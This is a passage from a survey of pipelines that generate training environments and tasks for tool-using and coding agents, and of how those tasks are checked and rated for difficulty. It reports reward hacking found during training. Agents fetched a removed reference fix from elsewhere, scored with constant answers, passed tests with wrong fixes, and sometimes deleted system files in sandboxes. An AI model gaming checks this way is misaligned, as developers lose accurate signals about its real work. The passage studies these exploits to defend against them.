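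They also test the program more thoroughly than Wang and colleagues do. One agent, which cannot see the code, sends 100 tool calls, including deliberately invalid ones such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. Another agent reads the code and the resulting changes and judges whether the tool behaved as it should. They keep only the 191 environments that pass at least 85% of these checks.

Even so, the two models that Wang and colleagues used to inspect EnvScaler classified 57% and 47% of its tasks as impossible. One likely reason is that EnvScaler's checks cover one tool call at a time. In a simulated shop, for example, every tool can work even though the order that a task mentions doesn't exist. Agent World Model makes such gaps less likely by designing the database around the tasks. The comparison between the two pipelines isn't entirely fair, though, because Song and colleagues generated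 EnvScaler with older models, GPT-4.1 and a Qwen3 model, and Wang and colleagues, who built Agent World Model, chose the judges.

### What training in these environments improved

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 models of three sizes on 526 of their environments, which contained 3,315 tasks. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 64 tasks, and each of the 1,024 attempts had its own copy of the database. A completed task earned a reward of 1, and a partly completed task earned 0.1. A badly formed tool call ended the attempt with a reward of −1.

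The table gives percentage scores for the eight-billion-parameter model. For the row on simulated tools, GPT-5 simulated the same tools instead of running their code.

| Training | BFCLv3 (function calls) | τ²-bench (customer service) | MCP-Universe (real tool servers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| Simulated tools | 52.5 | 31.3 | 6.2 |
| EnvScaler | 36.8 | 39.4 | 5.6 |
| Agent World Model | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |

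Programmed tools beat simulated ones on all three tests at all three model sizes. They also take less compute, since simulation needs a model call for every step. EnvScaler did best on τ²-bench, where the agent has to talk to a customer. Its training included conversations with a simulated user, which Agent World Model left out. Wang and colleagues suspect that EnvScaler's source tasks also overlap with the benchmark.

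The largest gain, on function calls, is less impressive than it looks. The model improved by 26.7 points on the questions that need the fewest calls but by only 1.1 on those that need the most, which is odd for training meant to teach long tasks. *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a possible explanation, because its retest found no gain on BFCL's "non-live" questions, which need only a single turn. Wang and colleagues had measured 59.6% on these questions before training and 80.4% after. The retest, which used a later version of the benchmark, measured 90.2% both before and after training.

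Wang and colleagues had every model use its tools through two general commands, one to list the tools and one to call them. Unlike the original model, their trained model had practised with these commands, so much of its gain probably came from familiarity with them. The improvement on τ²-bench is better supported, because Dong and colleagues also found one, from 26.2% to 34.4%.

The number of environments and the design of the verifier also mattered. Training the smallest model on ten environments made it much worse, while 100 brought substantial gains and 526 brought more. The eight-billion-parameter model scored 55.5% on function calls with a verifier that used only a judging model, 60.0% with one that used only code, and 65.9% with one that used both.

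One attempt shows why the combination helps. A tool error misled the agent into creating a duplicate event and adding a session to it. Every later call succeeded, so the record of the attempt looked fine, but the database comparison showed that the intended event had not changed.

### Agent-World: real interfaces and data from the web

Dong and colleagues take more from the outside world than Agent World Model, which takes only names. Their seeds are specifications of real MCP servers from a public directory called Smithery, documentation for other tools, and companies' product requirements documents. A research agent searches the web for data on the topic, stores it in files and adds to the collection over several rounds. A coding agent writes tools that work on those files rather than connecting to the live services.

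The coding agent also writes tests for each tool, and a tool stays if it compiles and passes more than half of them. This standard is lenient, since a tool can fail four tests in ten and still meet it. The process produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools.

Dong and colleagues create some tasks by starting with the solution. A model marks which tools depend on others. Looking up an order, for instance, requires the order number that another tool returns. A random walk that favours such links picks a sequence of tools, and the pipeline runs the sequence to get an answer. A model then writes a request that the sequence would satisfy, without naming the tools. For tasks that need loops or conditions, the model writes the request first, then a program that solves it, then a script that checks the answer. An agent tries every task five times, and the pipeline keeps only the tasks it solves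 at least twice.

Building a task from a solution ensures that the task can be solved, a guarantee that Agent World Model lacks. Song and colleagues object that working backwards from tool sequences often yields poor tasks, and that a task may have several valid solutions. Dong and colleagues allow for several solutions by grading the answer instead of the sequence of calls. Poor tasks are harder to avoid, because a request that a model invents to justify a random chain of tools may be one that nobody would make, even after another model has removed the illogical steps.

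The eight-billion-parameter model trained in Agent-World scored 51.4% on the newer version of BFCL, and the one trained in Agent World Model scored 40.0%. On MCP-Mark, another test with real tool servers, the scores were 8.9% and 2.4%. On τ²-bench, Dong and colleagues list an average of 61.8% for the Agent-World model, but the scores they give for the test's three parts average 54.6%. Both figures are well above the 34.4% scored by the model trained in Agent World Model.

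These results don't show that real interfaces and web data caused the difference, because the Agent-World models also learned to imitate 40,000 records from a stronger ByteDance model before reinforcement learning. Agent World Model didn't have this stage. The effect of the number of environments is clearer. As Dong and colleagues raised it from zero to 1,978, the average score on four test areas rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with the steepest gains before 500.

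Agent-World also used its environments to find weaknesses in trained models. After training, a model attempted new tasks, a diagnosing agent studied its failures, and the generator wrote more tasks aimed at them. Two rounds of this raised the larger Agent-World model's score from 52.4% to 55.8% on BFCL and from 29.5% to 38.1% on MCP-Mark's database tasks. The EnvScaler model also improved, but by less. Because the failures all came from generated tasks, this method can find only weaknesses that those tasks expose.

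### Coding tasks start from working software

Programmers have already written working software and tests for it, so a coding pipeline doesn't have to generate either. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes two ways to turn existing repositories into tasks for a coding model.

One way to build coding environments is to mine pull requests, which are proposed changes to a repository that often fix a reported bug. A pipeline splits each pull request into the buggy code, the fix, and the accompanying tests. An agent then builds a container (an isolated, reproducible installation of the software) and writes a script that must run both versions and distinguish the buggy one from the fixed one.

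The agents that built these environments sometimes took shortcuts. For example, a script might search for the text of the fix instead of testing what the program does. The Qwen Team filtered out such scripts and trained a model to build better environments. Another agent removed tasks that were ambiguous or whose tests didn't match the description.

The other way is to insert bugs into repositories that already have a working container and tests. Either a model or a set of fixed rules changes some of the code. The pipeline keeps the bug only if existing tests fail and undoing the change makes them pass again. A model then writes a bug report, and the pipeline removes the test files that would reveal the bug. This produced about 800,000 tasks.

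Inserting bugs applies the planted-error method from the spreadsheet example to code. A mined pull request contains a mistake that a programmer really made, and usually a description by someone who ran into it. With an inserted bug, only the surrounding code and the tests come from people. Models can probably imitate a wrong comparison or a missing check quite well, but a programmer's misunderstanding of what the customer wanted is harder to plant.

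Despite its 800,000 tasks, the Qwen Team limits generated data in the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning to what the model needs for common user tasks. Too much can make a model over-specialised and its answers less varied. The team also found that skills transferred poorly between scaffolds, the programs that give a coding model its instructions and tools. For instance, a model trained on records from the OpenHands scaffold did poorly in SWE-agent. A pipeline may therefore have to vary the tools and the interaction format as well as the bugs.

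### DeepSeek-V3.2: invented requests

DeepSeek's practice changed considerably between December 2025 and September 2026. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the company used about 81,000 tasks in real environments: 50,275 for web search, 24,667 for coding, and 5,908 for data analysis and similar problems in a code interpreter. Another 4,417 general tasks ran in 1,827 synthesized environments. The prompts came from the internet or from models, and none came from people's sessions with an assistant.

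DeepSeek used an agent to build general environments. For each one, the agent started with a category, such as planning a trip, collected data from the web, stored it in a database and wrote tools for querying it. It then proposed a simple task with a solution and a function to check it. The solution could reach the data only through the tools, so a solution that passed the check also showed that the tools were sufficient. If the solution failed, the agent revised either the solution or the checking function. Once the solution passed, the agent made the task harder step by step and added tools where necessary. DeepSeek kept the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

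One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, the day's two restaurant meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, and the limits are looser for cheaper hotels. Finding a plan that meets every condition takes a long search, but a program can check a proposed plan quickly.

On a sample of 50 such tasks, an experimental version of V3.2 succeeded on 12% of first attempts and GPT-5 on 62%. When DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on the synthesized general tasks alone, the model improved considerably on τ²-bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, whereas training only on search and coding brought no improvement on these benchmarks. This is good evidence that training in synthesized environments, without any logged requests, can improve a model's use of tools it has never seen.

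### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: logged sessions and failure reports

For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek still collected real sessions by encouraging employees and outside partners to use its latest model in their daily work and voluntarily send back their interaction data and feedback. The company builds mock versions of the tools that appear in this data, with the same input formats, outputs and rules. These include common office services and specialised business systems. An agent can practise on a mock accounting system thousands of times without affecting real accounts.

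Employees also report cases in which the model failed. The pipeline reconstructs the tools, the user's side of the interaction and the conditions of the failure so that the model can train on them. Unlike in Agent-World's diagnosing loop, people find these weaknesses while doing real work.

DeepSeek draws coding tasks from logged sessions and from public GitHub repositories with a minimum number of stars. It keeps the sessions that are very complex or in which the model did badly. Several agents then share the work of building the environments.

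1. A planning agent decides whether the project can run in a container and whether a program can verify the result. It picks a turn in the session, or a commit (a saved version of the code), as the starting point. It then designs several possible tasks and lists what to test, including existing features that must keep working.
2. A building agent installs the software, writes the tests and the task description, tries everything out, and removes traces of the solution.
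3. Several other agents attempt the task.
4. An inspecting agent reads their attempts and looks for factual errors, a faulty environment, tests that don't match the description, and openings for reward hacking.
5. A repair agent fixes what the inspector found and adjusts tests that are too easy or too hard. The task then goes through verification again.

Separating these roles makes sense because the building agent has context that its description may leave out, while the agents that attempt the task have only the description. If they all misread an instruction in the same way, the problem is probably the instruction. DeepSeek also rechecks tasks whenever a new training run uses them, since a stronger model may expose flaws that a weaker one never reached. It also trains the model to write better tasks by rewarding correctness and difficulty. Even so, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* calls the model's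 ability to construct its own tasks "far from perfect", which helps explain why so much of the pipeline consists of checking.

This also requires a lot of infrastructure. At its peak, DeepSeek's training used millions of sandboxes, or isolated environments, at once. Agents sometimes deleted system files or crashed their sandbox, and DeepSeek counts either as a failed attempt.

DeepSeek used standard training methods for V4.1-Flash and focused on improving the data. It concludes that better synthesized data and environments account for "essentially all of the observed gains" in post-training, the training that follows pretraining. The claim is plausible but partly follows from the set-up, because data is most of what can change when the methods stay the same. The claim also excludes gains from the new base model, which has nearly twice as many parameters as its predecessor's. The rise from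 54.4% to 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, reflects both the new base model and the post-training.

The claim also doesn't show how much the logged sessions contributed. DeepSeek published no ablation (an experiment that removes one ingredient and trains again) to separate their effect from that of the GitHub repositories, the mock tools or the number of tasks. It built V3.2 without logged sessions, so its later decision to collect them suggests that it expected them to help. The sessions come from employees and partners, and for coding DeepSeek keeps mainly the difficult ones, so they are better evidence of where the model fails than of what most customers ask for.

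### The six human inputs compared

The table compares these systems on the six inputs from the first section. SynthTools, EnvScaler and Agent World Model use no real artefacts beyond ordinary software such as Python. In most of the systems, models also write the success criteria and apply the selection rules, leaving people to set the thresholds. Qwen3-Coder-Next is the main exception, since its tests come largely from programmers. Only V4.1-Flash uses what happened when people relied on the model for their own work.

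| System | Seed | What the generator supplies from its training | Real artefacts | Standard of success | Selection | Outcomes in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthTools | 100 fields | Tools, tasks and the tools' replies | None | Known correct call for each step | Judging model removes unreliable tools | None |
| EnvScaler | Existing task collections | Rules, data, tools and new tasks | None | Model-written checks of the final state | 85% of test calls must pass | None |
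| Agent World Model | 100 website names | Tasks, data, tools and tests | None | Database comparison and judging model | Code must run, with some errors allowed | None |
| Agent-World | Tool specifications and product documents | Tool code and tasks | Tool interfaces, web data | Model-written rubric or script | Two successes in five attempts | None |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Pull requests, existing repository datasets | Inserted bugs and their reports | Repositories, fixes and tests | Mostly programmers' own tests | Tests must tell broken code from working code | None |
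| DeepSeek-V3.2 (general tasks) | Task categories | Tools, tasks and solutions | Web data | Model-written checking function | One success in 100 attempts | None |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Logged sessions, failure reports, repositories | Mock tools, task descriptions and tests | Observed tool interfaces, repositories | Model-written tests | Inspecting and repair agents | Failures and feedback from daily work |

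## Checking generated tasks and setting their difficulty

The pipelines in the previous section vary widely in how strictly they check their output. Agent World Model keeps an environment if its code runs, while DeepSeek has separate agents inspect and repair each task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Reflection AI, describes an unusually extensive set of checks. Reflection collected several million tasks from public sources, vendors and its own generators, and kept nearly one million.

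The table puts the checks in a workable order, with the cheap ones first so that the expensive ones run on fewer tasks.

| Check | A task passes if | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The environment runs | The software installs, starts and responds | Whether anyone can do the task |
| 2. Reference solution | The verifier accepts a known solution every time | Tests that accept anything, or an error that the solution and tests share |
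| 3. Null and wrong solutions | The verifier rejects doing nothing and rejects incomplete work | Wrong solutions that nobody tried |
| 4. Instruction against tests | The tests check everything the instruction asks for and nothing else | A misreading that the reviewing model shares with the generator |
| 5. Independent solvers | Several models reach the same result without the reference | Mistakes that all the models make |
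| 6. Search for reward hacking | An agent that tries to cheat fails | Hacks that a stronger agent would find |

### Checks that run code

For each command-line task, Reflection runs the reference solution five times and requires full marks every time. It also runs a do-nothing script five times and requires a zero every time. The repetition catches tests whose results vary from run to run.

In the shop example, the agent had to cancel Ms Hartley's March order and refund only the delivery fee. If the tests check only that the shop's program still responds, both the reference solution and the script that does nothing will pass, and the second pass reveals the fault. If the tests check only the cancellation, the script will fail as it should, so the developer needs a deliberately wrong solution that cancels the order but skips the refund to reveal the fault. *TerminalWorld* (2026) describes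 a pipeline that checks whether its tests reject incomplete solutions. When a check fails, an agent repairs the tests and, if necessary, changes the instruction to match.

Reflection also generates tasks that come with a wrong solution. An agent removes a feature from working software, and the task is to restore it. The hidden tests must fail on the software without the feature, which serves as the wrong solution, and pass on the original code.

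None of this shows that the instruction is fair. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) checked generated command-line tasks by running them, then had a model review 15,000 of them. The model accepted 5,902, rated 3,251 borderline and rejected 5,847. Other reviewers might be more lenient, but a working reference solution is weak evidence that a task is good.

### Checks that need judgement

A task's tests may require something the instruction never mentions, which makes correct attempts fail, or leave out something it asks for, which lets incomplete attempts pass. In *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026), 95.7% of the generated tasks passed the reference check, and these two mismatches caused 77% of the failures on a later quality review.

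Reflection uses separate agents to look for two kinds of problems with the tests. The first agent looks for reasonable solutions that the tests would reject and, where practical, writes one and runs it. The second lists the requirements before it opens the hidden tests, then checks whether violating each requirement would make a test fail. This order matters because a reviewer who has seen the tests can easily read their assumptions into the instruction.

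In another Reflection review, a judging model checks each task against three criteria, three times each, and a single negative answer rejects the task. If each check had a 5% chance of wrongly giving a negative answer on a good task, and the errors were independent, the nine checks would reject 37% of good tasks (1 − 0.95⁹). A developer can accept this loss when tasks are cheap to generate, but not when an expert wrote each one.

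Having several models solve a question independently is most useful in mathematics and science, where the main danger is a wrong reference answer. Reflection keeps a question only if the models agree on the answer. It also drops questions on which a strong model does worse than a weak one, since this suggests that the reference answer is wrong. Some disagreements arise because the question doesn't specify units or precision. When the reference answer was 3.5 m/s, the models judging answers were inconsistent about accepting 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s, so Reflection rewrote such questions to specify both.

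Agreement between models is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistake. Keeping only questions on which models agree also removes hard questions that only one model gets right, and those may be among the most useful for training.

### Searching for reward hacking

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task. Reflection built an agent that tries to get full marks with an incorrect or incomplete solution, gave it a list of known types of hack, and discarded every task on which it succeeded.

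The share of tasks found to be hackable depends heavily on the model attacking them. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) used models to attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs. A task counted as hackable if its tests accepted a fix that behaved differently from the reference fix on the same inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 found such fixes for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%. Some of these fixes may be valid alternatives, and the attackers also saw part of the reference fix. When Rajan hid that part from Sonnet 5.5, the rate fell to 32.0%. The model in training may still hack a task that another attacker could not, especially as it improves. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) also reports that blocking one exploit can leave others open.

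Rajan also examined attempts that had already been used as training data. Of 873 attempts that had passed their tests, 19.4% gave a different result from the reference on a case that the bug report described. A reviewing model classified many of the differences as harmless, such as a different ordering, but classified 6.9% of the 873 attempts as wrong fixes. No person labelled these cases, and a second model labelled more of them wrong.

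Repairing a weak test is harder than finding one. Rajan had a model write new tests to block the exploits, and 61.9% of those with a clear outcome rejected the reference fix. A judging model then decided whether each new test blocked its exploit. Of its positive verdicts, 61 could be checked by running the tests, and 30 of those were wrong. A repaired test therefore needs to go through the second and third checks again, and it has to be run, not just assessed by a judging model.

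### Faults that appear during training

Checks made before training can miss faults that only turn up during the run. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 147 environments. Most were their own, but many were public, and the team had trouble with nearly all of the public ones. For example, R2E-Gym included problems with empty descriptions, and TMax-15K lacked the reference programs that 982 of its tasks needed. Other sets exposed part of the solution. Although the team had audited the environments beforehand, it made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run.

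Every one to three days, the team checked 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for crashes, known signs of hacking, and large groups of sessions with identical scores. For the three best sessions in each environment, it reconstructed the submitted work to see what that work actually did.

The most common fault, found in 60 environments, was feedback that revealed part of the reference. Wrong grading or broken tasks needed fixing in 34, and some environments were in both groups. In 16 environments, an agent could get much of the score with a trivial response, such as the same answer to every case. In one of these, that strategy scored 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. Testing with a script that does nothing might miss this fault, so Zarov and colleagues recommend also testing constant and empty answers and checking that all of them score close to zero.

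When one shortcut was closed, the agents often found another. In one coding set, after the team had removed the original fix from the files, agents obtained it elsewhere in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Some of the protections also blocked honest work.

The training curve can't show these faults, because a successful hack raises the score just as a correct solution does. In small simulated experiments, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows the share of accepted answers rising while the share of correct ones eventually falls. Distinguishing correct answers from merely accepted ones required separate audits.

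### Why the pass rate matters

A sound task can still be useless for a particular model, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. If each of n attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of a mixed result is:

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all attempts succeed and that all fail.

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
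|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | >99% |
| 50% | 99% | >99% | >99% |
| 70% | 94% | >99% | >99% |
| 95% | 34% | 56% | 96% |

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of about 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Large groups of attempts make such hard tasks usable, as the table shows. With only eight attempts, a task with a 2% pass rate gives no signal 85% of the time.

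If developers retire a task at 70%, the likely reason is that the model has less left to learn from it, so the same computing time is more useful on a harder task. The formula does not explain the choice, because almost every group is still mixed at that point.

A pass rate of zero is ambiguous, because the task may be impossible or just too hard for now. One interviewee wanted a second annotator to solve such tasks without seeing the answer. Another suggested keeping some of them in the mixture, alongside tasks with pass rates of 5% and 30%, since they may become learnable later. A few attempts aren't enough to tell whether a task is impossible. In *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs*, all three attempts failed on 38% of tasks, but that would happen about half the time on a task with a true pass rate of 20%.

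Low pass rates also make reward hacking more dangerous. Under the formula in the first section, a single success among 64 attempts gets a weight of about +7.9, compared with about +2.6 for a single success among eight. If a task is impossible but the model hacks it in 2% of attempts, there is a 73% chance of at least one success in 64. The task will therefore usually look hard but solvable, and training will strongly reinforce the hack. A difficulty filter has to examine the successful attempts as well as count them. Reflection uses a judging model to do this.

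Some tasks are easy or hard only because they are flawed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* mentions missing context, overly strict memory limits and questions that reveal their own answers. Developers should fix these flaws before measuring difficulty, or the difficulty filter will keep some of the flawed tasks.

### Envs-FORGE: harder, easier or different

*Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) chose a rewrite for each seed task according to the model's pass rate on it, whereas most expansion methods treat seeds the same whether or not the model can already solve them. It used 100 seeds, each a complete command-line task with an instruction, data files, a reference solution, tests and a container.

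1. The model attempts each seed several times, which gives an estimate of its pass rate.
2. The method considers six possible rewrites. It can make the task harder, make it easier, or vary it at a similar difficulty, and each of these can either stay with the same skills or move to neighbouring ones. It assumes that a harder version lowers the pass rate by 0.25 and an easier one raises it by 0.25. For neighbouring skills, the assumed change is 65% as large.
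3. Each rewrite gets a frontier score of exp(−(q − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.2²)), where q is the predicted pass rate. The score is 1 when q is 0.5, about 0.61 when q is 0.3 or 0.7, and 0.04 when q is 0 or 1.
4. An optimisation program picks one rewrite for each seed, and a model rewrites all five parts of the task together.
5. The pipeline accepts the task if it passes checks on format, file paths and overlap with the test sets, and if its reference solution gets full marks.

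For a seed that the model always solves, a harder version that uses the same skills has a predicted pass rate of 0.75 and scores 0.46, while a variation scores 0.04. One seed that the model never solved involved setting up and monitoring a live logging service. The easier version replaces the live service with fixed log files, but the agent still has to detect repeated restarts and count errors.

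Because every seed received exactly one rewrite, the optimisation program mostly just picked the highest of six scores for each seed. Its total for the 100 seeds was 49.9, or about 0.50 each. Even a seed with a pass rate of 0 or 1 can reach 0.46, so the model probably always solved or never solved most of the seeds. The assumed changes in pass rate are fixed guesses. Wu and colleagues say these guesses serve only to rank the options, and they did not test them against the finished tasks.

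In one Envs-FORGE example, the seed task asked the agent to repair several corrupted chess games and solve puzzles, and had a pass rate of 0.533. The method chose to create a variant of the same difficulty. The new task has one game with one illegal move, and the instruction gives both the move and its correction. It is almost certainly much easier than the seed, but it passed the only test of whether the finished task worked, which was whether the reference solution got full marks. Envs-FORGE doesn't check whether a null or wrong solution fails. A review for leaked answers would have caught this task.

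Wu and colleagues compared their method with three fixed recipes: Self-Instruct, Evol-Instruct and few-shot prompting, which asks for a close variant of each seed. Each produced 100 accepted tasks, which they used to train a Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters. The model made eight attempts at each task. The tests tb-core and tb-2.0 are versions of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems. Scores are percentages.

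| Training tasks | Candidates built | Tokens (millions) | tb-core | tb-2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 40.0 | 23.0 | 73.4 |
| Few-shot | 210 | 2.44 | 43.2 | 24.1 | 74.6 |
| Self-Instruct | 194 | 2.27 | 45.6 | 27.3 | 75.2 |
| Evol-Instruct | 195 | 2.52 | 46.8 | 25.6 | 75.8 |
| Envs-FORGE | 203 | 2.88 | 49.2 | 29.4 | 77.1 |

All four methods had to build about two candidates for every task they kept. Envs-FORGE used the most tokens, about 28,800 per accepted task, although its two listed components total only 2.48 million tokens.

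On tb-core, Evol-Instruct alone gained 6.8 points, compared with 9.2 for Envs-FORGE. On the other two tests, the best fixed recipe gained about two-thirds as much as Envs-FORGE. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on choosing a different rewrite for each seed. It may come from what all the methods share, such as the seeds, the joint rewriting of all five parts, the reference check and the reinforcement learning. The experiment can't separate these effects, because Wu and colleagues did not train a model on the 100 original seeds or on unchecked tasks.

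The recipe still seems to matter, since few-shot prompting gained only 3.2 points on tb-core with the same seeds and checks. But the differences between the better recipes are small. Envs-FORGE leads by 2.1 points on tb-2.0, or about two of the test's 89 tasks, and the best fixed recipe changes from one test to another. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since the training runs weren't repeated. A developer with limited time would probably do better to improve the seeds and checks before building a more elaborate way to choose rewrites.

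### What a bad task costs

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people, nine of them in writing. Several said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though especially complex software work can cost $20,000. Environments cost extra, and one figure given for a high-quality copy of a product like Slack was around $300,000. Interviewees found it hardest to keep quality up as they made more tasks, and one lab researcher complained about the many quickly made, buggy copies of websites.

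Barber and Denain compare these prices with about $2,400 of computing per task, a figure from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). The calculation assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per training run, or $2,400 over five runs. This was a projection for a year ahead, although Barber and Denain present it as current spending. At the 100,000 tokens per attempt that Erdil and colleagues considered typical in August 2025, the five-run total is $480. The calculation also assumes a retail price and a large number of attempts per run. With 16 attempts instead of 64, the cost would be a quarter as high.

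Erdil and colleagues sell training environments, so they benefit if labs pay more for each task. Their basic argument still holds, because a developer who saves $100 on a task and then wastes $480 of computing on it has lost money. They concluded that labs would move away from generated tasks towards ones that experts build by hand. Reflection, by contrast, found vendors' tasks good but expensive, and relied on its own generators to get enough good, difficult tasks.

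By the same arithmetic, generating tasks can be worthwhile if the checks are good. At $15 per million tokens, an accepted Envs-FORGE task cost about 43 cents to generate, not counting the computing needed to run it. Eight trial attempts of 500,000 tokens each would cost $60, far more than generating the task but only an eighth of the cost of one training run. A developer can therefore discard generated tasks freely, but should expect to spend much more on checking tasks than on generating them.

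### Which checks need a person, and how to audit a sample

Programs can do the first three checks if they have well-chosen wrong solutions to try, and models can do most of the work in the other three. People can't read every task in a very large set. Rajan notes that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2, another software benchmark, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. That averages about 33 minutes for each task in the set, a rate at which Reflection's million tasks would take about 550,000 hours. Even after the repair, an attacking model could hack 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

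A person still has to decide what counts as success when that requires knowledge of the field. In Rajan's audit of scientific tasks, one grader accepted a reconstructed map whose values were all 34% too high. Whether that is a fault depends on how much error the method normally produces, which can't be determined from the test code. People also have to judge whether anyone would really make the request, and measure how often the reviewing models are wrong. Reflection has expert annotators measure this for the more than 15 quality checks its models perform.

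A useful audit needs a random sample to estimate how many accepted tasks are faulty, and a targeted sample drawn from where faults are likely, such as the best sessions and the repeated scores that Zarov and colleagues checked. Combining the two samples would exaggerate the estimated fault rate. Tasks from the same seed often share a fault, so the random sample should cover many seeds.

*Meta-Task* (2026) describes an audit of 50 random tasks per generation method, with a model scoring each task against 19 criteria. People could feasibly review 50 tasks too, but a sample that small gives only a rough estimate of the share that are faulty. If reviewers find no faulty tasks, the true rate could still be about 6%. If they find five, it is probably between 4% and 21%.

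For each task, the reviewer should first read only the instruction and the starting files, and write down what a correct result must contain. They should then compare that list with the tests, and after that look at one attempt that passed and one that failed. They should not see the model's verdict until the end, because it would influence their judgement. The audit should also include a few rejected tasks, because otherwise nobody will notice if the checks reject good ones. If the audit finds a fault, the developer should search the whole set for it and correct the generator, then draw a new random sample to estimate the remaining fault rate.

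## Generating tasks without human seeds

A difficulty filter removes tasks that a model always or never solves. Self-play goes further by training the task generator, called the proposer, not to produce them. The proposer's reward depends on how well a solver, usually the same model in a second role, does on the tasks, so they can get harder as the model improves. Magpie also worked without seed prompts, but it produced a fixed dataset.

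One round of self-play usually goes like this:

1. The proposer writes a task, often after reading a few earlier ones with an instruction to write something different.
2. A program or a model checks that the task is valid and works out a reference answer.
3. The solver attempts the task several times.
4. A checker compares each attempt with the reference answer.
5. The solver earns a reward for each correct attempt. The proposer earns little or nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and more if the results are mixed.
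6. Training updates both roles, and the next round begins.

The reward has to keep the proposer from writing impossible tasks, as it would if it were rewarded for every failed attempt, or trivial ones, as it would if it were rewarded for every successful attempt.

### Absolute Zero: Python supplies the answers

Zhao and colleagues use one model both to propose tasks and to solve them. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the solver must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Python runs each proposed program twice and rejects it if it crashes or gives different results.

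If p is the solver's pass rate, the proposer's reward is 1 − p, or zero when p is 0 or 1. One success in eight attempts gives a reward of 0.875, and four successes give 0.5. The reward is therefore highest for tasks that the solver almost never gets right, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours moderate difficulty.

Because the answers come from Python, the proposer can set problems that it cannot yet solve itself.

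After self-play training, a seven-billion-parameter coding model averaged 50.4% across coding and mathematics tests, compared with 48.6% for the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. Training on human-selected problems still worked better for mathematics alone, where the self-play model scored 39.1% and a model trained on 484,000 curated problems scored 45.8%.

The benefit also depended on the starting model. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively. The smallest seemed to stop improving on the kinds of task used in training after about 200 steps, while the larger two kept improving. Llama-3.1-8B, which started out weaker at code, gained only 3.2 points from self-play and 4.5 from human-selected mathematics problems.

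In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested which part of this loop keeps training stable. They trained a small model to predict the output of Python programs, using different rewards, with and without the check on proposed programs. With the check, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71% under every reward they tried, even one that only measured whether the solver's answers agreed with each other. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward, including those that used Python's correct answers.

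Accuracy stayed at 65% when the check let through 20% of the faulty programs, but fell to 0.4% when it let through 40%. An average over several tests was still slightly above its starting value at that point, so a developer who watched only the average would have missed the collapse.

Even a strict check did not prevent a plateau. The model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly, and stopped improving after about 440. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training pool. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks from time to time, though the method would then no longer be seedless.

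### R-Zero: the solver's majority answer

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) also removed the interpreter in *R-Zero*. A proposer and a solver start as copies of the same model and take turns training on mathematics questions in ordinary language. The solver's most common answer serves as the reference answer. The proposer's reward is highest when half of the solver's attempts give that answer, and it is penalized for questions worded like others in the batch. Huang and colleagues reported gains of 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning for Qwen3-4B-Base.

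Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), two of whom helped develop R-Zero, ran the method for longer in *Questioning the Questions* and found that the gains did not last. The model's mathematics score peaked in the third round at 2.9 points above the starting model's, but by the tenth round it was 11.6 points below the starting model's.

One cause was a growing share of faulty questions. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 76.5% of a sample valid in the first round and only 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero's difficulty filter made this worse, since only 27.6% of the questions that passed it in the fifth round were valid. Ambiguous or contradictory questions tend to produce split answers, which both the reward and the filter treat as a sign of useful difficulty.

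Li and colleagues tested the effect of invalid questions by training a model on two versions of a 1,273-question set. One version contained 507 invalid questions, and the other contained repaired versions of them. Training on the faulty set raised the model's average score on seven mathematics tests only slightly, from 46.2% to 46.5%, while training on the repaired set raised it to 49.9%.

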